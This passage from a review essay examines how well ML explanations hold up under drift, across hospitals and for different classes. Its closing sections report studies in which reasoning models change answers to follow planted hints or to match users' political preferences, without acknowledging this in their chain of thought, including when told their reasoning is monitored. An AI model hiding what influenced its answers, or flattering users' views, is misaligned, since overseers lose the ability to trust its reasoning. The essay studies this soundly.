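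### Making credit explanations steadier

John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, tried to adapt explanations to drift. The lending data run from 2015 to 2024 and appear to be simulated. Default rates rise from about 15% to over 23%, and unemployment jumps during a recession in 2020 and 2021. Each year a new model, made of many decision trees, learned from all earlier years and made predictions for the next one. John compared ordinary SHAP with three adapted versions:

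- Reweighting: adjust each feature's SHAP value according to how far that feature's distribution has moved.
- Sliding background: use only recent borrowers as the background data.
- Surrogate: train a simple linear model to imitate the SHAP values, and use it to correct them when they depart sharply from past patterns.

The sliding background stabilized the explanations most consistently. The surrogate did nearly as well but needed slightly more computation. Reweighting helped in some years and did harm in others.

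Ordinary SHAP was already stable from year to year, which left little instability to remove. John compared each year's average feature importances with the previous year's and found cosine similarities of 0.991 to 0.998 for ordinary SHAP, where 1 means the same proportions. The overlap between successive top-ten lists, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, was never below 0.818 (9/11), so at most one of the ten features was replaced. Rankings varied more, with correlations from 0.758 to 0.912. The figures in the paper's conclusion, about 0.995 for cosine similarity and 0.89 for rank correlation, are both within the ranges for ordinary SHAP.

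All of these numbers measure steadiness. John did not measure fidelity, although one of the robustness tests could be mistaken for a fidelity test. In that test, lowering each borrower's credit score by 10% raised the predicted chance of default by about 0.05. This is a sensible check on the model, but it doesn't test fidelity because the result would be the same whatever the explanation was.

Without a fidelity score, we can't rule out that steadier explanations are worse. In the recession years, income and employment status gained influence in the model and credit score lost it, so a faithful explanation had to change too. The surrogate is the riskiest of the three methods here because it pulls attributions back towards earlier patterns. Reweighting has a different flaw, which is that after a few SHAP values are rescaled, the values generally no longer add up to the model's output.

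A change in feature importance can still be a useful warning about the model. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, predicted how strongly gene transcripts respond to an experimental treatment of human cells. Linear models trained on one cell line still worked fairly well on another, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between predicted and measured responses. Models trained on data from day 2 failed on data from day 7, with a correlation of 0.01. The important features were fairly similar across the two cell lines but changed sharply over time, so a researcher who compared them could have suspected the failure in advance. The study covered only one change of cell line and one change of date, and it did not test whether the feature importances were faithful to the models.

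### Jet engines with one and six operating conditions

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. The task is to predict an engine's remaining useful life (RUL), counted in cycles and capped at 125. The engines run under one operating condition in two of the dataset's four subsets and under six in the other two.

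The models in this table are all LSTMs, a kind of neural network for sequences. The model's input is the sensor readings from an engine's last 30 cycles, and an attribution assigns each reading a number. Nguyen and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which sets three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero and measures how much the prediction changes. To score both methods, they set the 20% of readings ranked highest by each method to zero and measured the change in predicted life.

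| Operating conditions | Types of fault | Engines tested | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 40 | 35.8 cycles | 35.3 cycles |
| Six | One | 20 | 41.5 cycles | 60.8 cycles |
| Six | Two | 20 | 35.1 cycles | 51.6 cycles |

The methods nearly tie with one operating condition, but occlusion leads by about 47% in both subsets with six conditions. Nguyen and colleagues write that the ranking "does not reverse" and that occlusion "still" comes out ahead, although Integrated Gradients was half a cycle ahead with one condition. A maintenance team that compared the methods only on single-condition engines would have had no reason to prefer occlusion.

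Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate network for each subset, so occlusion's similar lead in the two six-condition subsets is some evidence that the lead is not due to chance. But they trained each of those two networks only once and for fewer rounds than the single-condition ones, so the number of conditions is not the only difference. Occlusion may also have an advantage because it sets readings to zero, as the test does, although it did the same with one condition and gained nothing there.

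They did not include a random control. Zeroing a fifth of the readings at random might also change the prediction a lot, especially in a network that has to distinguish six conditions. The zeros may also be unrealistic readings in some conditions, which is one reason raw deletion scores are hard to compare between conditions.

The result for six conditions is also an aggregate. If the conditions were equally common, occlusion could score 70 in five of them and 15 in the sixth and still average 60.8. Each of the 20 engines contributes one 30-cycle window, so sorting the windows by the condition in their last cycle would leave three or four per condition, too few for a useful comparison. An engineer can learn from the experiment which method does better on a mixture of conditions, but not whether its explanations can be trusted in an engine's current operating condition.

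In single-condition tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding a little noise to the inputs barely changed the ranking of the readings, with a correlation of 0.98 for both methods. When they retrained the network on the same data with a different random seed, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Retraining can therefore change an explanation a good deal even without drift, which is why the comparison missing from Ozechi's study matters.

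### Chest X-rays, one finding at a time

Medical imaging researchers have split explanation scores by type of finding for several years. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven methods that produce heat maps for image classifiers. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the X-rays, and a separate group did the same to show how closely experts agree. Of the seven methods, Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the activity in a late layer of the network, generally came closest to the outlines.

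Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap with the outlines was 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists. It was 76.2% worse for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray.

The classifier's heat maps could be poor even when its predictions were good. It was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device in only 36% of cases, a share called the hit rate. Saporta and colleagues used only X-rays on which the model had correctly detected the finding, so classification errors can't explain the low figure. *MedicalPatchNet*, a later paper that proposes a self-explaining classifier, also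 reports a hit rate for each finding on the same data.

High hit rates are easier to achieve for some findings than for others. An enlarged heart fills much of the picture, so a random point has a fair chance of landing on it, but a small lesion is easy to miss. *Pathology Transport* (2026) includes a random control, which can show how much of a score comes from the size of the target. The paper tests a heat map that marks where a network fails to reconstruct the image. The heat map worked very well on artificial lesions, but on 80 real X-rays its hit rate was 0.11, compared with 0.18 for a random map. The difference is only about six X-rays and could be chance, but the heat map was plainly not finding the disease. On real images, ordinary anatomy such as the edges of ribs caused most of the reconstruction error.

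All these scores, like those in the hate-speech study, measure plausibility, not fidelity. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration give the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading the patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights this information would be implausible but faithful. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether a poor result comes from the model or the heat map.

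Lago and colleagues also varied a machine setting directly, in this case radiation dose, which few others have done. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, so no one was exposed to radiation. As the dose changed, the model's accuracy stayed stable but its heat maps fluctuated noticeably. They also tested fidelity by scrambling the model's parameters and by masking the highlighted region, but they do not describe fidelity results for each dose. It is therefore unclear whether the low-dose heat maps were less faithful or correctly showed the model using different parts of a noisier image.

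### The same findings at another hospital

Moving a model to a new hospital changes the equipment, the patients and the mix of diseases at the same time. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet (a type of network common in medical imaging) and a vision transformer to classify X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both classifiers on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

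For each finding that a classifier reported, researchers measured how strongly the Grad-CAM heat map concentrated on the chest. Their measure, enrichment, is the share of the heat map inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. A heat map spread evenly over the whole image scores 1.

With all findings pooled, the DenseNet's median enrichment hardly changed between NIH and Stanford (a difference of −0.010, 95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.028). But when Chapagai and colleagues looked at findings separately, enrichment had dropped significantly for five of the six they could compare and risen significantly for none. It fell by 0.230 for an enlarged heart and by 0.193 for a collapsed lung. In Hanoi, the pooled score also hardly changed, although enrichment had dropped for four of ten findings.

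The pooled score stayed level because the mix of findings was different. Suppose one finding has an enrichment of 1.8 and another 1.4, and the model reports them equally often, for an average of 1.6. At a new hospital both fall by 0.1, but the finding with the higher score now makes up three quarters of the reports. The average is 0.75 × 1.7 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 1.6, exactly as before. (The study uses medians, which don't combine so neatly, but a change in the mix can hide a decline in the same way.)

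Enrichment doesn't measure fidelity, so the drop doesn't prove that the explanations got worse. The DenseNet may have been using more of the image outside the chest. The direction of the change also varied across classifiers. The transformer's pooled enrichment rose by 0.203 at Stanford, and in Hanoi its enrichment fell for four findings and rose for two.

Hit rates varied with both the finding and the hospital. Across all the findings radiologists had marked, the DenseNet's hit rate was 49% at NIH, 54% at Stanford and 33% in Hanoi. It was 96% for enlarged hearts at NIH and 5% for thickening of the lung's lining (pleural thickening) in Hanoi. Target size probably accounts for part of that range.

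Pooling can also create an apparent difference between hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment could separate the DenseNet's correct reports from its false alarms, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pooled over findings, the AUROC was 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi, which made the heat maps look informative only in Hanoi. Within single findings, the median was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Most of the apparent improvement came from which findings the model reported in Hanoi and how often each was wrong.

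Heat maps offer little practical benefit to a hospital that wants to use them to screen out errors. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's reports were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced this to 50.3%, but keeping the half in which the model was most confident reduced it to 42.1%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of false alarms slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

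## Can the metric itself stop working when conditions change?

A deletion score can be lower in one condition because the explanations are worse or because the test behaves differently there. Explanations might score lower on heating days than on cooling days even if every explanation were perfect. The score depends partly on the altered inputs the evaluator creates and on the scale of the model's output, and both can vary with the condition.

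### How the same deletion can have different effects

Suppose the building's model also receives the outside temperature, which averages 30°C on cooling days and 5°C on heating days. The yearly average is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 5 = 28.75°C, which is close to the cooling-day average because cooling days are much more common. An evaluator who replaces the temperature with that yearly average therefore barely changes the input on a typical cooling day. On a heating day, the same replacement produces an input in which the building is heating its rooms while it is almost 29°C outside, a combination absent from the model's training data.

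Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that two models can agree on all realistic inputs and differ on unrealistic ones. A deletion test could then give the same explanation a different score for each model, although nobody using the models would notice the difference. They add that an evaluator can choose the values that replace deleted features so that the test reproduces the calculation of SHAP or LIME, which guarantees that method a perfect score.

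Even a realistic replacement value can be uninformative in some cases. On a cooling day with ten hours of sun, replacing sunshine with zero lowers the prediction by 100 kWh. On an overcast day, the same replacement doesn't change the prediction, because sunshine is already zero. Yet SHAP, with cooling days as background, would correctly give sunshine −80 kWh on the overcast day, because the average cooling day has eight hours of sun.

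The output's scale matters most for probabilities, which move less near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. This probably explains the noise-test gap between men and women in the German credit data. In a logistic regression, the weighted sum of the features is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the probability p. Removing a feature that contributes 2 to the log-odds lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50 if the log-odds start at 2, but only from 0.998 to 0.982 if they start at 6. The score is more than 20 times lower in the second case, so a condition in which the model is very confident will tend to get low scores. Measuring the change in log-odds would fix this, but it would not make the altered inputs more realistic.

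### Comparing with random deletion

An evaluator can try to allow for such differences by running a random control in each condition. Suppose these are the results:

| | Condition A | Condition B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked features | 35 | 60 | B |
| Delete random features | 7 | 20 | B |
| Difference | 28 | 40 | B |
| Ratio | 5 | 3 | A |

The raw scores are better in B. But the output also changes more in B when the evaluator deletes features at random, and the ratios are better in A.

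Using the ratio is also a choice, and whether it is a good one depends on why random deletion has more effect in B. The ratio is the right correction if B's output varies on a larger scale. For example, doubling both of A's numbers gives 70 and 14, which doubles the difference but leaves the ratio at 5. If unrealistic inputs instead add a fixed amount to the effect of every deletion, the evaluator should use the difference, since adding 13 to both of A's numbers gives 48 and 20, which leaves the difference at 28 but cuts the ratio to 2.4. Both effects can occur at once, and an evaluator usually doesn't know how much each contributes.

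The highest possible ratio also varies. If a model relies on only one of ten features, deleting that feature moves the output ten times as much as deleting a random feature does on average, so a perfect explanation scores 10. If the model relies equally on all ten, every explanation scores 1. An evaluator who can find the most effective deletion could report what share of the possible improvement over random deletion the explanation achieves. If the best deletions move the output by 42 in A and 100 in B, the explanations achieve 80% and 50%. If the best deletions move it by 63 and 70, they achieve 50% and 80%.

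Ratios are also sensitive to error in the control. If A's control had been estimated at 12 instead of 7 because of too few random draws, its ratio would have been 2.9, just below B's. Averaging the ratios of individual cases also gives a different result from dividing the average score by the average control. Two cases with scores of 30 and 40 and controls of 2 and 12 have the same averages as A, but their ratios are 15 and 3.3, which average 9.2.

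### A test that responds to only one class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that deletion tests can work for one class and detect almost nothing for another. They trained two kinds of neural network on four public time series datasets and explained the predictions with five attribution methods. They then replaced time points with zeros, random noise, local averages and other values.

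Their degradation score compares two orders of deletion. They delete up to half of a series, starting with the highest-ranked points, and record the probability of the predicted class at each step. They then repeat this starting with the lowest-ranked points. The score is the average amount by which the probability is higher in the second run. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the order made no difference.

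In one detailed case, a network trained on the FordB dataset and explained by occlusion, scores for class 0 clustered around zero with every named replacement scheme, while many scores for class 1 were well above zero. To expose such gaps, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average. With two classes and the penalty at full strength, the adjusted score is

(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

where a and b are the two classes' scores and the classes are equally large, as in their samples. This is just the lower of a and b. On the FordA dataset, occlusion averaged 0.205 for one of the networks when they replaced points with zeros, but its adjusted score was −0.001. The other class must therefore have scored about 0.41, and the average describes neither class.

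The mix of classes can then determine the published score. On the Wafer dataset, the corresponding average was 0.278 and the adjusted score was 0.016, so the two classes scored 0.016 and 0.54. One class makes up 89% of the series in the full test set. With that mix, the average would have been about 0.48 if the common class had the higher score and 0.07 if it had the lower one.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate some replacement values with a particular class. If a network associates a flat stretch of zeros with class 0, then putting zeros into a class-0 series strengthens the prediction that deletion should weaken. Alternatively, the network may predict class 0 by default whenever it doesn't detect the class-1 pattern. No deletion would then change a class-0 prediction much, and even a perfect explanation would score about zero. But the explanations for class 0 may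 really have been worse, and researchers can't check this on real data because nobody knows the correct explanations.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) made artificial series of 150 time points, each containing random noise and one pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave. Both classes had the same pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long. Because they knew where the pattern was, they could calculate a second score for how well the highest attributions matched the time points that contained it.

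The two scores usually disagreed about which class had the better explanations. The location score was higher for class 1 in seven of eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. For individual series, the correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. In one case, occlusion explained a network that distinguished weak sine waves from strong ones:

| Score | Class 0 (weak wave) | Class 1 (strong wave) |
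|---|---|---|
| Location of the pattern | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Degradation, replacing with zeros | 0.56 | 0.23 |

At most one of these scores can be right about which class has the more faithful explanations. The location score may be wrong, because a network may not use the whole pattern. It could recognise a weak wave by the absence of high peaks, or a level shift by its edges alone, and a faithful explanation would then miss much of the pattern.

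### Reliability from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had found similar problems in images several years earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results before relying on it. They applied several fidelity metrics to four attribution methods and one image classifier, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For comparison, they included an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the classifier.

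For each image, they ranked the methods by score, then measured how consistent the rankings were using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the same ranking of methods on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The average scores had very narrow confidence intervals because there were so many images, but they were still a poor guide to which method would score best on a new image.

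The average rankings also depended on details of the test. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient came first, but when they used random colours, SHAP did. They also tried replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should leave the output almost unchanged if the explanation is good. This largely reversed the ranking and put the edge detector among the best methods. They think the edge detector did well because it ranks large plain areas last, and filling them with an average colour removes little information.

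Scores also differed by object class. Explanations of frog pictures scored better than those of other classes when the top-ranked pixels were deleted first, but worse when the lowest-ranked were deleted first. An evaluator reporting scores by class could therefore make the frog explanations look better or worse than the rest by choosing the order of deletion.

The results also depended on the classifier's confidence, which was over 99% on 59% of the images. In the test that deletes the lowest-ranked pixels first, SHAP did worse than random deletion across all images, but better on the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one classifier, and they present their results as evidence that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

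### Avoiding unrealistic inputs

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. The model being tested is then familiar with altered images because it was trained on them. But retraining takes a lot of compute, the new model isn't the one that needed explaining, and, as Tomsett and colleagues note, ROAR can score only explanation methods, not individual explanations.

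Later researchers kept ROAR's aim but tried to avoid its second round of training. For time series, Turbé and colleagues included altered inputs in the original model's training. Rawal and colleagues proposed the AXE metric, which uses predictive accuracy, as ROAR does, but needs no altered inputs. For each case, it finds the real cases most similar to it on the top-ranked features and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for the case being explained. In their tests, AXE detected every attempt to disguise a discriminatory model by manipulating its behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

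But a feature can predict the model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If the building's model ignored outside temperature but used the heating mode, an explanation that named temperature could still score well on AXE. The score also depends on how varied the outputs are. In a group where a credit model approves 95% of applicants, almost any features will predict its decision about 95% of the time, so AXE needs a random control in each group as well.

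### Why fidelity criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) attributes these conflicts to three choices that the general idea of fidelity leaves open. An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original (comparison), what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour (assessment), and how to combine the results (aggregation). Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in these terms. For example, comprehensiveness deletes the features the explanation names and gives a high score if the output falls a lot. Sufficiency keeps only those features and gives a high score if the output falls only a little.

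An explanation can pass one of these two criteria and fail the other, and a change of condition can reverse both results. Suppose a model stops a machine during normal running if either of two sensors reads high, but during start-up only if both do. Both sensors now read high, and the explanation names only the first.

| Test | Normal running | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sensor 1 | The stop signal remains (worst score) | The stop signal disappears (best score) |
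| Keep only sensor 1 | The stop signal remains (best score) | The stop signal disappears (worst score) |

An engineer who ran only the first test would conclude that the explanation works during start-up and fails in normal running. The second test would support the opposite conclusion. The results differ because one test measures whether the signal depends on sensor 1 and the other measures whether sensor 1 is enough to cause it. Neither contains a measurement error.

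Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, which in their illustration is at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile only just good enough for approval, because the reasons should show applicants where they fell short. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test how often the choice of profile changes the reasons given.

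When comparing conditions, replacing features on heating days with averages from other heating days keeps the inputs more realistic. But the mode then never changes, so the test can't check whether an explanation gives the mode the right importance. Replacing them with yearly averages or values from a cooling day lets the test check this, but may create days that could never occur.

### Testing explanations with small nudges

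Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how the output should change when the input does. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this method to explanations. If an explanation ranks one feature above another, increasing the first by a fixed number of standard deviations should change the prediction more than increasing the second by the same number.

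They tested SHAP and LIME on 16 models of California house prices and 27 models of red wine quality, choosing models whose error was within 15% of the best. Their rank score is the correlation between two rankings of the features, one by attribution and one by effect on the prediction.

| | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank score | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
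| Cases where the top feature failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |

Random attributions had a rank score of about 0 on both datasets, so a difference in the control doesn't explain the lower scores on wine. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the wine features are harder to rank because there are eleven and they are correlated. They also caution that failing such a test doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is wrong.

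The building example shows how a correct explanation can fail the test. On a heating day with 60 people and 8 hours of sun, SHAP with heating days as background attributes +20 kWh to people and 0 to sunshine, because 8 hours is the average. Suppose one standard deviation is 10 people or 3 hours of sun. Increasing each feature by one standard deviation changes the prediction by 20 kWh for people and 30 kWh for sunshine, so SHAP ranks them in the wrong order for this test. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the day with an average day, while the test measures the effect of a small change. LIME's coefficients are closer to what the test measures, which may partly explain why it scored higher on both datasets. The drop from housing to wine could therefore reflect worse explanations, a worse match between the test and the explanations, or both.

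### Can a near-perfect classifier have empty explanations?

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) claim that models with an AUROC above 0.99 can have degenerate or uninformative explanations. They trained models to predict four levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. They had only 253 records, including three in the smallest class, and checked explanations for 30 test cases.

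The claim rests mainly on an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees and had an AUROC of 0.992. For some cases in which the model was almost certain, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background data, so all zeros can be correct only if the two are equal. This might happen with the output for a class that the model almost never predicts, but the paper does not specify which of the four class outputs it explains.

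The other evidence is a fidelity score that stayed at 0.620 whether the researchers replaced the 3 highest-ranked features or 82 of the 83. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that overconfidence had made the score uninformative. The score is 1 minus the relative change in the output, so replacing three features changed the output by 38% on average, and replacing 79 more did not increase that average. The score would also stay constant if the model used only those three features and the explanation correctly identified them. Replacing three random features would have helped distinguish the two possibilities, but the study had no random control.

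The formula also gives high scores when the output barely changes, but the paper treats high scores as evidence that the features were important. For a neural network, LIME's top three features scored 0.984, which by the formula means that replacing them changed the output by only 1.6%. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good explanations, but this study is weak evidence that the explanations were empty.

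### Checks to make before comparing conditions

An evaluator should run a random control in every condition, with the same number of deleted features and the same replacement values as the main test. Tomsett and colleagues used 100 random orderings of the pixels, which scatter the deletions across the image. Heat maps often highlight connected patches, so deleting random patches of a similar size would be a fairer control. Publishing the control's score beside the raw one lets readers calculate both the difference and the ratio. If the two measures rank the conditions differently, as in the example of A and B, the evaluator needs a reason for choosing one measure over the other.

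The comparison should also use several replacement schemes, such as the overall average, the average within the condition, and values copied from a randomly chosen real case in the same condition. Copying several features from one case preserves the relationships among them, though they may still clash with the unchanged features. Baer and colleagues recommend including replacements that push predictions towards different classes. If heating days score lower under one scheme and higher under another, the evaluator hasn't shown that the explanations for those days are worse.

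Finally, the evaluator can run the same test on a model whose feature effects are known, using explanations taken directly from its formula. Because these explanations are correct, any gap between conditions must come from the metric or the data. Suppose heating days averaged 3 hours of sun instead of 8, while cooling days still averaged 8. The yearly average would be 7.75 hours. Replacing sunshine with that value moves the prediction by 47.5 kWh on an average heating day and 2.5 kWh on an average cooling day. The model responds equally strongly to an hour of sun in both modes, so the 19-fold gap comes entirely from the replacement value.

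The evaluator needs to know the model's formula for this check, because someone who knows only which pattern was put into the data can't tell how a trained network uses it. Comparing explanations with the formula's coefficients would also be insufficient. Rawal and colleagues show that common agreement scores, which compare only the order and signs of the features, can't distinguish a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 from one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a simple formula behaves predictably on unrealistic inputs and a neural network may not.

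## Do explanations of language models also fail in particular conditions?

Researchers can explain a language model with attributions, which give every word a number, as in the study of "she" and "he" sentences. Two other kinds of explanation are now common. Many recent models write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they answer, and people read it as an account of how the model reached the answer. Researchers also describe simplified versions of a network's internal computation, such as the few components that produce most of its performance on one task.

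Neither written reasoning nor an account of the model's internals ranks the input features, so an evaluator can't test it by deleting the top five and checking how the output changes. For written reasoning, fidelity usually means whether the text mentions something that changed the answer. For an internal account, it means whether the simplified version behaves like the full model, much as with a surrogate. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Written reasoning is especially prone to this because it is so fluent.

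### Does the reasoning mention the hint?

In the most common test, the evaluator asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch. The score is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. This is a bit like a deletion test in reverse, because the evaluator adds an influence and then checks whether the explanation includes it.

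Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on average and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

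| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
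| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The sixth hint only changed the order of the options, so the reasoning had no text to mention.)

The average of 69.7% is about twice the rate for the earlier-conversation hint, which has little effect on the average because it changed few answers. Every model saw every hint with every question, but only the cases where a model switched its answer count, so each hint's weight depends on how often models switched in response to it. An evaluator of tabular attributions doesn't have this problem, since every method can explain the same test cases.

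The differing weights can distort comparisons between models. With Sonnet 4 as the judge, Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B on four of the five hints and lower only on the professor hint (24.2% against 45.6%). Yet its overall score was 68.3%, against 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. If both models had the mix of hints in the table, Qwen3.5-27B would average about 74% and GPT-OSS-120B about 75%. Nearly all of the 17-point gap therefore comes from differences in which hints changed each model's answers.

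The choice of judge matters just as much. The professor hint has the second-lowest score in one column and the highest in the other, probably because a phrase like "the professor believes" passes the keyword test even if the answer didn't depend on the hint. Young writes that relative rankings are stable across the two procedures, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh among the models to first.

His DeepSeek-R1 score of 74.8% is also nearly double the earlier 39%. He suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. The two figures therefore don't show that reasoning has become more faithful.

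In a separate keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. He describes this as suppression, but he told the models to give their final answer as a single letter, so they had little reason to mention the hint there.

The test covers only one planted influence. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may also still be faithful, according to an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that Young cites. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard benchmarks with no hints added. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful there, though not entirely.

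### Hard questions and helpful hints

Young's questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate science questions. He says he reports fidelity separately for the two sets, but the paper gives only the models' accuracy on each.

The design of a hint test can also determine how hard its questions are. *CRoS* (2026) keeps questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then suggests a wrong answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses questions that the model gets wrong and suggests the correct answer. The two scores therefore apply to questions of different difficulty for the model.

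Whether the hint is helpful or harmful may make an even bigger difference. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an average of about 48%, far from the rate for either kind.

Hard questions also make the score less reliable. A model that is unsure may switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose the reasoning mentions the hint in 75% of the switches it caused and in none of the accidental ones. If 5% of the switches on easy questions and 20% of those on hard questions are accidental, the scores are 71% and 60%, although the reasoning is equally faithful. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions partly to make accidental matches rarer. Another option is to replace the hint with an irrelevant sentence and count how often the answer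 still switches to the same option.

### When the influence comes through a tool

AI agents get much of their information from tools, such as an email search, as well as from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares these two sources in 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a vote on resettling refugees after seeing signs that the user is liberal or conservative. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The text is either a summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

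Among answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers checked how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, the reasoning did so more often when the text indicating the preference was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when that text stated the preference directly. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

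But a low score matters less if the model rarely follows the preference. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate

unreported adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

For example, a model that matches the preference in 60% of answers and reports it in 80% of those has an unreported rate of 12%, while a model that matches it in only 10% and never reports it has a rate of 10%. On this measure, tools were still worse than messages in every model, but only by 3 to 21 percentage points.

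Some of the matches may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model had taken a firm position without seeing the preference, but a model could still agree with the user for other reasons. Across the 15 models, 58% of answers matched when the message stated the preference directly, compared with 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's output. If 30% of answers would have matched anyway, the preference would account for 28 of every 58 matches in the first condition and 13 of every 43 in the second. Even reasoning that reported every real influence would then score only 48% and 30%. This may partly explain OLMo's wide gap, because its answers seldom matched preferences that came from a tool.

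### Explanations that respond to instructions

A language model writes its own reasoning, so an instruction can change the explanation as well as the answer, whereas an attribution method calculates its explanation from outside the model. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source. The gap in unreported adoption between tools and users' messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models reported less of the influence from users' messages, where their reporting had been better. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

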